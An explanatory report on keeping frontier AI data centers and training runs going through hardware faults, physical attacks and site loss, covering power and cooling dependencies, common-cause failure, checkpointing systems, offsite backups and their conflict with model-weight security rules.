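# Hardening, redundancy and disaster recovery for frontier AI compute

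## What does it mean to protect an AI data center against disabling attack?

An AI data center is a group of buildings containing specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Companies train and operate frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, in a small number of these sites. Protecting a site against disabling attack means keeping it running or resuming its work elsewhere. Preventing theft of a model is a separate goal, and the two goals can conflict because each backup copy of a model is another copy that could be stolen.

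The sites are few because they are enormous. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research organization Epoch AI puts OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas at $32 billion, with a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and an electricity demand of one gigawatt, about the same as Seattle's. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five sites of a gigawatt or more to come online in 2026, each with a different operator. The record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

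In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

### From the grid connection to the fiber

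Grid power arrives at 110,000 volts or more. According to *The Anatomy of AI Power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a substation on the campus steps the voltage down and feeds switchgear, the heavy breakers that connect and isolate circuits. Between the switchgear and the computers is an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system that carries the load for the short time generators need to start. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes another layer of batteries inside the racks, the cabinets that hold the processors. These batteries react in under a thousandth of a second.

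Operators differ a good deal in how much they rely on the grid. Abilene was to start on its own gas-fired generation and add a grid connection later. The plans for one of Anthropic's Project Rainier data centers include 238 emergency diesel generators. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the GPUs at its Fairwater site near Atlanta have no on-site generation, UPS or second power feed, because the company judged the local grid reliable enough to do without them.

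Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. A current Nvidia rack packs 72 GPUs into half a square meter of floor and draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center uses. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the processors and passes its heat to water. The water flows to chillers, large refrigeration machines that release the heat outdoors, either directly into the air or through evaporative cooling towers. Song and colleagues estimate that cooling uses up to 10–20% of a site's power.

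The GPUs also have to exchange data constantly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a network with switches in each rack, switches that connect the racks in a zone, a layer that connects the zones in a building, and a mesh between nearby buildings. Long-distance fiber connects the campus to its users and to other campuses.

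Some failures along this chain stop much more of the site than others. A failed rack removes 72 GPUs from a cluster that may hold hundreds of thousands, but the grid connection, the cooling plant, the top layer of the network and the fiber routes off the campus serve the whole site. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) models a gigawatt site as two GPU clusters and a battery, sharing one cooling system and one connection to the transmission network. The model places the battery on the computers' side of the power-conversion equipment and the cooling plant on the grid's side. A battery in that position can power the processors but not their cooling, unless the conversion equipment can also send power in the other direction.

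*Decoded*, an explainer on the strikes by the Indian newspaper Mint, points out that damage to shared power or cooling equipment can disable a facility even if its servers are intact. Much of this equipment also stands in the open. Epoch AI estimates that the eight computer buildings planned for Abilene cover about 10% of the campus, and satellite images clearly show the rows of chillers around them.

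### Training can wait, users cannot

Training a large model is one job spread across a whole cluster. The GPUs compute a step, which takes about 20 seconds on Meta's system, combine their results and begin the next. Salpekar and colleagues explain that in the usual synchronous arrangement, every GPU must be working at once, and a single failure sends all of them back to the last checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the run needs to continue from a given step: the model's weights, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight (the optimizer state), the position in the data and other run state. Meta's newer design lets the other groups of GPUs continue while a failed group restarts, though all the groups still work on the same job.

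Despite this fragility, an interrupted training run can resume later, and the work already done keeps its value as long as the checkpoint survives. If a run stops for a week and loses no work, it finishes a week later. Assuming Abilene's $32 billion must be recovered over five years, each idle day costs about $17.5 million.

Serving users, which the industry calls inference, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses from training. The operator loads copies of a finished model onto separate groups of GPUs, and each copy answers its own requests. When one group fails, the others can take over its requests if they have room. But users are waiting for answers, so the operator can't make up a lost day of service later. Distance hardly matters for inference. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes about ten seconds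 to write a thousand-word answer. Distance limits training much more. In Meta's network, the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack.

Protecting a training run means preserving its accumulated work, which requires a safe checkpoint and, eventually, another machine that can load it. For serving, the finished weights are easy to copy, but spare capacity is scarce and must already be installed elsewhere when the site goes down. Large banks of diesel generators are more useful to a serving cluster than to a training cluster, which needs backup power mainly for the few minutes it takes to write a last checkpoint and shut down cleanly.

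Microsoft's decision to leave out backup power looks sensible in this light, although the company's stated reason is the quality of the Atlanta grid. But campuses do not stick to one kind of work. Microsoft advertises Fairwater as suited to a range of AI workloads, and when an operator switches a training campus to serving users, those users depend on a level of protection chosen for work that could wait.

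### Four losses and the terms for measuring them

The most common loss is a failed component. Engineers measure how often this happens by the mean time between failures, the average interval between interruptions of a machine, a cluster or a run. If parts fail independently and any one failure stops the job, the job's mean time between failures is that of a single part divided by the number of parts. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on restarting training quickly, gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours for a typical GPU, which is nine to eleven years. In a job that uses 30,000 of these GPUs, one will fail about every three hours. The same calculation applies to network links. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure in under half an hour even if each link had a mean life of five years.

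Operators recover from a component failure with a spare and a recent checkpoint stored nearby. Designers describe spare capacity relative to N, the amount of equipment the load needs. If a hall needs ten chillers, N+1 means installing eleven, and 2N means installing twenty, a complete second set. With N+1, taking one chiller down for maintenance leaves no spare.

In a temporary site outage, the computers and data are intact, but the site has lost its power, cooling or network connection. The operator needs a backup supply or has to wait until service is restored. The usual measure is availability, the share of time in which a system works. It equals the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. An availability of 99.9% ("three nines") allows almost nine hours of outage a year, and 99.99% allows 53 minutes. Microsoft claims that its Atlanta site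 can reach 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9%.

Availability is not a helpful measure once a site is destroyed. Epoch AI estimates that a campus like Abilene takes around two years to build, and a two-year outage would use up 2,000 years of the downtime allowed at 99.9% availability. Electrical equipment can lengthen the outage, since the average wait for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Song and colleagues. Recovery then depends on what exists elsewhere, and two other measures describe it. The recovery point is how much recent work may be lost, measured as the age of the newest usable copy. The recovery time is how long it takes to restore the service or resume the training run.

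Both depend on the kind of loss. Suppose a training run writes a checkpoint every hour to storage in its own building and sends one copy a day to another state. The run loses at most an hour of work after a GPU failure, but up to a day after a fire that destroys the building, and more if the latest copy was still in transit. A single advertised recovery point therefore means little unless the operator states which kind of loss it covers.

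A war, an earthquake or the collapse of a power grid can disable a data center and its neighbors at the same time. A backup in the next town may then be unreachable even if it is undamaged, and the nearby data center that was supposed to take over may also be down. The operator needs to keep both the backup and the replacement capacity far enough away that the same event would not affect them.

### Why an attack defeats spare equipment

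Spares work because independent failures seldom coincide. If a site has two power supplies that fail independently, and each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, both are down 0.0001% of the time (0.001 × 0.001), or about half a minute a year.

Real supplies share things: a substation, a maintenance crew, a batch of faulty breakers. Engineers call one event that disables several supposedly independent backups a common-cause failure. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets out a simple way to count it in its handbook for risk analysts. Call the total unavailability of one supply Q, and let β (beta) be the share of its failures that also hit the other. Each supply then has an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a common part, βQ. Both supplies are down when the independent parts happen to coincide or when the common cause strikes:

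((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

If each unit has a 0.1% chance of failing (Q) and 5% of failures are shared (β), the chance of losing both units is about 0.00009% from coincidence and 0.005% from a common cause. Together, these make the pair about fifty times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures that hit both supplies (β) | Both down | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
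| 5% | about 0.005% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | about 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
| 100% | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |

Adding identical units does little about this. In this model a common cause disables every unit in the group, so a third supply with the same 5% weakness cuts downtime by about 28 seconds a year and leaves 26 minutes. Using different types of equipment helps more, but people overrate it. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both types of backup feedwater pump, those driven by electric motors and those driven by steam turbines.

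An attacker looks for such shared parts. Random faults occur regardless of what else is broken, and most affect something small, like a memory chip or a cable. Someone who wants to stop the campus will target the substation or the chiller yard, or will hit the main supply and the backup on the same night. For that event β is close to 100%, even if years of maintenance records suggest a lower value. One attack can disable all twenty chillers of a 2N design if they stand in one row.

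The last line of the table is still too optimistic, because its 0.1% comes from ordinary faults and excludes attacks. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for attacks by a hostile government. Attackers also adapt to defenses, so a stronger wall around the transformers makes the power line outside the fence a more attractive target. A good record of grid reliability, such as the one Microsoft relies on in Atlanta, is evidence that the grid can withstand storms and worn equipment, but only weak evidence that it can withstand sabotage.

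### Harden, duplicate, disperse, recover

Hardening and duplication are two of the four ways an operator can respond, and each addresses a different part of the problem. Hardening makes a facility able to withstand blast, impact, intrusion or electromagnetic effects, so fewer events disable it. It does not protect equipment outside the fence. Duplication adds spare units, from a second fiber route to a complete second power system. It works very well against independent faults, but its value against an attack depends on how far apart the duplicates are.

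Dispersal spreads capacity over separate sites so that no single event removes most of it, which lowers β in the formula above. Serving is easy to disperse because user requests can be sent to another site, but dispersing training slows communication between GPUs. Recovery means preparing to continue elsewhere if a site is lost, with copies stored out of the attacker's reach and a cluster large enough to use them. That may be enough for a training run, which can tolerate a delay. A service with millions of users would also need the second cluster to be standing ready, and keeping a cluster of that size idle is very expensive.

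## How does a training run survive everyday hardware failures?

A training run on tens of thousands of GPUs has several hardware faults a day, so operators have automated most of the recovery and published a good deal about it. After an attack, they would rely on the same checkpoints and nearly the same restart procedure.

### One failed chip idles the whole cluster

A frontier model does not fit on one GPU, so the training software splits it across many. Several GPUs share the arithmetic of a single layer and pass the results to the GPUs that hold later layers. The cluster runs several replicas of the model, each on different training text. In each training step, every replica computes gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to improve its answers on that text. The GPUs add up the gradients from all the replicas over the network and use the total to update their weights before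 starting the next step.

No GPU can continue without that total, so if one stops, the whole cluster goes idle within one step. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the usual communication libraries need a full list of participants when the job starts and cannot drop one later. The operator therefore has to close all the connections and restart every process, even though nearly all the machines still hold correct weights in memory.

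### From the fault to the next useful step

The first step is to detect the fault. A GPU that hangs, unlike a process that crashes, leaves no error message. NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library, waits ten minutes by default before timing out, according to *FFTrainer*. ByteDance shortens the wait by polling its machines every few seconds. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the company's ByteRobust system detects an operating-system fault in 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10 and a dead network card in 30.

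Finding the faulty machine can take longer than noticing the fault. Error logs usually point to it within 2 to 15 minutes, but when a job hangs, every machine shows the same symptom. Meta's engineers wrote a tool that records which GPU is waiting for which and follows the chain to its end. When they injected about 1,500 faults into jobs of a few hundred GPUs, the tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. ByteRobust lists the functions that each process is executing, treats the most common pattern as healthy, and removes the whole group of machines that contains the outliers. On a 9,600-GPU job, that means evicting eight machines when usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this because leaving 64 GPUs idle wastes far less compute than leaving all 9,600 idle.

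The job then needs a replacement machine. At Meta, returning all the GPUs to the scheduler and requesting a new set can take five minutes. To avoid such delays, Meta and ByteDance both keep warm standbys, which are machines that have already passed their health checks. ByteDance calculates how many standbys it needs from the failure rate of a single machine, assuming that machines fail independently, and keeps enough for 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, that is four. But one failed switch can take out 32 machines together, and then the job has to wait for the scheduler.

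The machines must then rebuild their communication groups, the sets of connections through which they exchange data. This step takes longer on larger clusters. Even with Meta's modified version of NCCL, it takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

Each GPU then loads its part of the checkpoint. According to *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight. Two bytes hold the working copy, and the other twelve hold a more precise copy and the optimizer's two running statistics. For a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3, the checkpoint is 5.7 terabytes.

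Finally, the run repeats the steps it had completed since that checkpoint. The first step after a restart is slow because the processes have to compile code and refill their data queues. At Meta, that step can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

Meta's engineers found that the restart sequence took up to ten minutes on 98,000 GPUs even with standbys, apparently not counting the repeated work. They did not have the resources to run the test several times at that size, and some steps take much longer in one restart than in another.

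### How often large runs fail

The best-known record comes from Meta's Llama 3 run of 2024, which used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. Han and colleagues report 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and attribute 58.7% of the unexpected ones to GPUs. *MoFa* (AIH Training Team, 2025) singles out the high-bandwidth memory attached to each GPU. Dividing the run's 1,296 hours by the 419 unexpected interruptions gives a mean time between failures of 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours, the result of dividing by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones.

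Meta has since reported on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours, only slightly more frequent than in the earlier run, which had half as many GPUs. GPU memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions. Another 122 came from devices on the servers' internal connections, including solid-state drives with a firmware bug that made them read-only. Cooling caused two. The job spent 95–97% of its time training.

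Over three months, ByteDance's ByteRobust system identified 38,236 explicit failures, which left a clear error, and 5,948 implicit ones, mostly hangs, across 778,135 jobs. These totals seem to leave out 1,599 network errors listed in the same paper. Engineers also stopped jobs on purpose 9,582 times to change code or data. The totals do not give a failure rate for a large run because they cover the whole company's jobs, most of which must have been small.

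Two of ByteDance's production runs, both on 9,600 GPUs, are more informative. One trained a conventional model for three months; productive time reached 97%, and the system resolved 175 incidents. The other trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word, and had 125 incidents in one month. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the custom code that such models need. Of the 125 incidents, 31 were deliberate restarts and 14 ended with engineers' recent code being rolled back, so a good part of the lost time did not come from broken hardware.

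*Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini Team, 2025) reports several hardware interruptions an hour on a run that used multiple groups of 8,960 TPUs, Google's own chips, but does not give the total number of chips. The run spent 93.4% of its time computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a goodput of 93%, down from 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Goodput is the share of a cluster's time spent on training progress that is kept. By that definition, the figure should be about 89%, because about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks while the team debugged the model.

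Salpekar and colleagues report one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, but they call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. The older records suggest a lower rate. Scaled to 100,000 GPUs, Llama 3's failure rate would be one every 30 minutes, and the 32,000-GPU job's would be one every 50 minutes. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection of 0.23 hours between failures for 131,072 GPUs, which is equivalent to 18 minutes for 100,000, so the two figures may share an origin. Eighteen minutes is probably pessimistic for mature hardware, but even with 50 minutes between failures, ten-minute restarts would take up a fifth of the run.

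### How often to save a checkpoint

A run that rarely saves loses a lot of work at each failure, and a run that saves all the time makes little progress. Let C be the time for which a checkpoint blocks training, M the mean time between failures, and T the training time between two checkpoints. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure can come at any point in the interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, and it does so once in every M. The share of time lost is therefore:

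C/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM)

Young's approximation puts the best interval between checkpoints at √(2CM), where C is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the mean time between failures. At that interval, the run loses a fraction √(2C/M) of its time, half to saving checkpoints and half to repeating work lost in failures.

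With Llama 3's M of 3.1 hours (11,160 seconds) and a checkpoint that blocks training for 60 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 60 × 11,160) = 1,157 seconds, or about 19 minutes, and the run loses roughly 10% of its time. If the checkpoint blocks training for only 5 seconds, the best interval is about 5.5 minutes and the loss is 3%.

Four times as many GPUs cut M to a quarter and, because of the square root, double the loss.

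| Mean time between failures (M) | Blocking time (C) | Best interval | Time lost before restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs) | 60 s | 19 min | 10% |
| 3.1 hours | 5 s | 5.5 min | 3% |
| 30 minutes (Llama 3's rate at 100,000 GPUs) | 60 s | 8 min | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 5 s | 2.3 min | 7% |
| 18 minutes (Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs) | 60 s | 6 min | 33% |
| 18 minutes | 5 s | 1.7 min | 10% |

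Restarts of length R add roughly a further R/M to the fraction of time lost. A ten-minute restart therefore adds 5% when M is 3.1 hours, a third when M is 30 minutes and 56% when M is 18 minutes. In the last case, eight of every 18 minutes remain, so Salpekar and colleagues conclude that a synchronous run on 100,000 GPUs would be productive only 44% of the time. Their calculation leaves out repeated work, so the true figure would be lower. The approximation also becomes less accurate toward the bottom of the table, because it assumes that the interval and the restart are both short compared with M.

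### What the faster methods survive

C, the time each save pauses training, is the easiest quantity to reduce. In asynchronous checkpointing, the server copies GPU memory into its own main memory, lets training continue, and writes the copy to storage in the background. Wan and colleagues compared methods on 16,384 GPUs with a 256-billion-parameter model. A conventional save blocked training for 13 seconds, an existing in-memory method for 0.18 seconds, and ByteRobust for 0.02 seconds. ByteRobust's delay is shorter because it moves the data while the network is otherwise idle. With a delay that short, the best interval between saves is about one training step, so ByteRobust can save at every step, and little work has to be repeated after a failure.

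Where a copy is stored determines which failures it survives. GEMINI, an earlier checkpoint system unrelated to Google's models, keeps one copy in the server's own memory and another in a neighboring server. If the software crashes, the process reloads from its own server, and if a server is lost, its replacement reloads from the neighbor. Both copies are lost if the two servers are in a rack that loses power. When Kim and colleagues tested GEMINI on 64 GPUs with partly prepared spare machines, recovery took 88 seconds, including 53 seconds to repeat lost work.

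TierCheck adds a third tier, remote storage. It saves recent changes as small, compressed records in the server's own memory and in a neighbor's, and sends a complete checkpoint to remote storage less often. It deletes the old records only once the complete copy has arrived. Han and colleagues keep the neighbor's copy in the same rack because whole racks seldom fail and connections between racks are slower. TierCheck recovered 3.6 to 6.9 times faster than older systems after a software crash and 1.3 to 2.5 times faster after the loss of a rack. But the test cluster had only 16 GPUs, too few to show what happens when thousands of servers send checkpoints to the same storage.

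Once saving takes almost no time, restarting accounts for most of the time lost. The system in *FFTrainer* saves only state that no other GPU holds, and loads it while rebuilding the connections. Older software does these steps one after the other. The system also gives each GPU just two permanent partners in other servers, so the connections are quicker to set up. On 128 GPUs, recovery time fell from about 1,000 seconds to 29. The gain may well carry over to bigger runs, since two partners are enough at any cluster size, but a test on 128 GPUs cannot confirm that.

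Sometimes a training process crashes even though the hardware is fine. At ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large jobs, and Kim and colleagues cite a 256-GPU study in which the share was 73%. Their system, Leto, has a separate program on the same server manage the weights and optimizer state, so that they survive a crash, and keeps a second training process ready to take over. On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint systems. In a simulation with 131,072 GPUs and one such crash every ten minutes, over 95% of the time was productive. If the GPU itself is broken, though, the run still needs an ordinary checkpoint. Leto's value therefore depends heavily on how many failures a restart can fix, and the results from ByteDance's much larger jobs suggest that the lower share is typical.

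Google and Meta have gone further by keeping the rest of the cluster running when hardware fails. The system behind *Gemini 2.5* drops the affected slice of chips and continues at about 97% of full speed. Training pauses for tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when waiting for healthy machines. Google's newest training machine, Ironwood, uses movable mirrors to route light between blocks of 64 chips, so a spare block anywhere in the machine can replace a failed one. With 9,216 chips, Ironwood can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 spare blocks. Jouppi and colleagues explain that without these optical switches, each of the 2,304 host computers would have to be available more than 99.9% of the time. If each were available exactly 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time.

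Meta divides its 98,000 GPUs into twelve replicas of 8,192. A failed replica restarts, copies the current weights from a healthy one while the others compute a step, and contributes zeros to that step's total, after which all twelve are identical again. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this would raise productive time from 44% to 80%. Out of every 18 minutes, the cluster trains for eight at full strength and for seven with eleven replicas, and stalls for three: (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18. (The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, which does not give 80%.)

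Their one full-scale trial fell slightly short of this. The cluster stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, so the same calculation gives 72%. Half of the first stall came from a software bug and from a system that smooths the cluster's power draw when all its GPUs stop together. The engineers had found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the trial. In tests on much smaller models and only 256 GPUs, they found no lasting effect on the finished model from losing replicas.

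*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each portion of the training data to several groups of machines, so that another group can process it if one fails. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, training finished 40–50% sooner than with conventional replication. However, the method needs two to three times the computation. That is not worthwhile at 100,000 GPUs, where Meta's approach loses 20–30% of training time. It might be worthwhile at 600,000, where Meta's failure rate would interrupt training every three minutes.

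*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes CheckFree, a method for recovering from failures without checkpoints. If the machines holding a group of layers fail, CheckFree replaces the lost layers with a weighted average of the layers before and after them. Neighboring layers are similar enough in function for training to recover, though it needs extra steps. The method cannot replace two adjacent groups lost together, and it needs an extended version to replace the first or last group. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters and ran on a single eight-GPU server with simulated failures. CheckFree makes sense for cheap rented GPUs that can become unavailable at any moment, but an operator who can save an exact copy in 0.02 seconds has little reason to accept an approximation.

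| Method | Restores from | Crashed process | Lost server | Lost rack | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | Own and neighbor's memory | Yes | Yes | No, if both copies are in it | 64 GPUs, by Kim and colleagues |
| ByteRobust | Memory and disks of own and another server | Yes | Yes | Only if the backup is in another rack | 16,384 GPUs |
| FFTrainer | Neighbor's memory | Yes | Yes | Only if the neighbor is in another rack | 128 GPUs |
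| TierCheck | Own memory, neighbor's memory, remote storage | Yes | Yes | Yes, more slowly | 16 GPUs |
| Leto | Memory on the same server | Yes | No, needs a checkpoint | No, needs a checkpoint | 72 GPUs |
| Meta's replicas | Memory of a healthy replica | Yes | Yes | Yes, if another replica is intact | 98,000 GPUs |
| CheckFree | Average of neighboring layers | Approximately | Approximately | Not if adjacent groups of layers are lost | 8 GPUs |

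### Chips that give wrong answers

Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong numbers without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to it, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), and Google expected one such event every week or two, according to its first report on its models, *Gemini* (2023). In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, corruption and related numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to just seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

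Replicas do not protect against a wrong gradient. They all apply the same summed gradients, so one error changes the weights in every replica in a single step. The next checkpoint then saves the corrupted weights. If the operator keeps only the newest checkpoint, restoring it brings back the corrupted model, so the operator also needs older checkpoints and has to find out when the corruption began.

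The main way to catch a chip that corrupts results is to repeat a calculation that should give the same answer every time. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the intermediate results of each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of those, or about one in 6,700 of all steps, involved real hardware corruption. The comparison usually identified the faulty chip within minutes, while earlier runs had needed hours. Errors too small to make the measurements look suspicious would still get through, so Ironwood's hardware also repeats a random sample of operations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle. This has exposed defective chips that passed every other test.

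Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of such faults, so ByteDance cannot rely on it. As a last resort, ByteRobust arranges the machines in a grid and reruns a reduced version of the job on each row, then on each column. The faulty machine is where the failing row and the failing column cross. This works if only one machine is faulty and the fault recurs during the test. Wan and colleagues report that only 1.23% of failures in their large jobs reached this procedure, but those failures are slow to resolve. Recovery took over an hour on average when the training calculation had produced invalid numbers, compared with a minute and a half for a common GPU error.

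### When the whole building fails

Main memory and GPU memory lose their contents when the power goes out. If a whole building loses power without enough warning to save a checkpoint, the working weights, the copy on the same server and the copy on the neighboring server all disappear. Solid-state drives keep their data through a power cut, but a fire or a missile can destroy them along with the servers.

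Storage that engineers call remote may not help either, because it could be in the next hall. TierCheck uses the word to mean storage outside the training servers.

Meta's replicas are better placed, because the twelve were spread across four buildings and each healthy one holds a complete set of weights. But losing a building would remove about three replicas at once, and Meta's engineers tested the loss of only one replica. The buildings are also close together, so a single event could stop all of them. Meta would then have to restart from its last checkpoint in persistent storage. It writes one every 100 steps, which at 20 seconds a step is every 33 minutes, nearly twice the 18 minutes between failures. That interval is workable day to day only because a failed replica can copy its weights from a healthy one. With no healthy replica left, the run would lose up to 33 minutes of work, or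 possibly everything if the storage was also in the affected area.

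## How can training checkpoints be backed up without making them easier to steal?

Copying a checkpoint to a site outside the area a disaster could affect is mostly a matter of file size and bandwidth. Protecting the copy from theft is harder, because it is as valuable to a thief as the original.

### How old the offsite copy will be

At 14 bytes per weight, a full checkpoint of a model with one trillion weights is 14 terabytes (TB). The 16-bit weights needed to run the finished model take up only 2 TB of that. One trillion weights is a realistic size, since *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on spreading a model across GPUs, includes tests on an internal model with two trillion.

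The link has to carry all 14 TB, rather than only the 2 TB, because the backup must include the optimizer state. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that a run cannot restart successfully without it, and according to *LLMTailor* (2026), leaving it out can cause large spikes in the model's error when training resumes. Sending 14 TB, or 112 trillion bits, takes about 19 minutes at 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and 3.1 hours at 10 Gb/s, assuming the link runs at full speed and carries nothing else.

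The recovery point is longer than the transfer time. Suppose the operator sends a new checkpoint every T minutes and each transfer takes D minutes. A checkpoint saved at noon arrives D minutes later and remains the newest complete copy until the next one arrives, T + D minutes after noon. If the site fails just before then, the run loses T + D minutes of work. On a single link, T cannot be shorter than D, so the shortest possible recovery point is 2D, which is 37 minutes at 100 Gb/s and 6.2 hours at 10 Gb/s.

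At the $17.5 million a day estimated earlier for a campus like Abilene, losing 6.2 hours of work costs about $4.5 million, and losing 37 minutes costs about $450,000. The faster link is worth having, but even the slower one preserves nearly all of a months-long run.

Smaller checkpoints would also help. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a method that shrinks the model's weights 16-fold and halves the optimizer state. If the high-precision copy of the weights counts as optimizer state, a 14 TB checkpoint shrinks to about 6 TB, which takes 8 minutes to send at 100 Gb/s. Part of the saving comes from storing numbers less precisely, so the restored run is not an exact continuation. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a method for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behavior. It saves only some of the layers each time, and its checkpoints were on average five times smaller than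 an earlier method's. The operator has to combine layers from several saves to restore the model, so the offsite store must keep all of them.

### Why security guidance limits copies

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which the research organization RAND (2024) defines five security levels for AI developers. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report deals only with theft of the weights and leaves their availability out of scope. Its limits on copying and outgoing data tighten with each level:

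| Level | Intended to stop | Rule on copies or outgoing data | Effect on a 14 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | A few central locations; 20 people able to copy; several people approve each copying operation | Occasional copies only |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A hardware cap on all connections, for example 5% of the weights' size per year (100 GB here) | 140 years to send |
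| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | An isolated network that releases at most 50 GB a month | 23 years to send |

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the caps were extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5). *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) has since proposed a national program to get there. The most detailed attempt so far, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would confine the most sensitive models to "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. A company could have several enclaves but could not network them directly. Any transfer above an enclave's outgoing limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. If a courier carrying backups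 leaves once a day and takes six hours, the recovery point (the most training a disaster could erase) is 30 hours.

Disaster recovery, by contrast, calls for more copies, stored far away and kept up to date. Thiergart and colleagues list availability among their goals, but none of their ten groups of controls covers contingency planning. US federal practice puts backup and recovery in that group, as in the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Contingency Planning (CP) Standard* (2024). The omission may be temporary, because their first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

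RAND's SL4 indirectly includes contingency planning. It calls for controls equivalent to the strictest tier of FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, and FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning* controls include recovery objectives and restoration priorities. An operator that follows SL4 in full therefore needs a recovery plan for a 14 TB checkpoint that it is not allowed to send out over its network.

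### What a thief gets from an unfinished model

A thief can use finished weights immediately. According to RAND, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. A checkpoint from the middle of training is a weaker model that usually has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

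An unfinished checkpoint may be worth more to a rival with a large cluster than the model's current abilities suggest, because the rival can use the optimizer state to continue the run. A checkpoint taken 80% of the way through saves 80% of the computation, provided the rival has suitable data and software. The accompanying configuration files may also reveal parts of the training recipe. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats such know-how as something to protect in its own right.

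A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need most of the checkpoint. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take a version with 4 bits per weight, which still performs decently. For a model with a trillion weights, that version is 0.5 TB, less than 4% of the 14 TB checkpoint. In a mixture-of-experts model, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. An alarm that goes off only when 14 TB leaves the building is therefore nearly useless against theft.

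### Encrypt first, then split

Encryption does the most to keep backups from making checkpoints easier to steal. The training site encrypts each checkpoint before sending it and stores the key somewhere else. A thief at the backup site then gets 14 TB of data that can't be read without the key, so the secret to guard is only 32 bytes. Encryption barely changes the size of the data, so the transfer takes about as long. Any compression has to come first, because encrypted data does not compress.

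RAND recommends 256-bit encryption from SL2 upward, but it does not exempt encrypted copies from its SL5 rules. That caution is understandable, since an attacker could steal the encrypted data now and the key years later.

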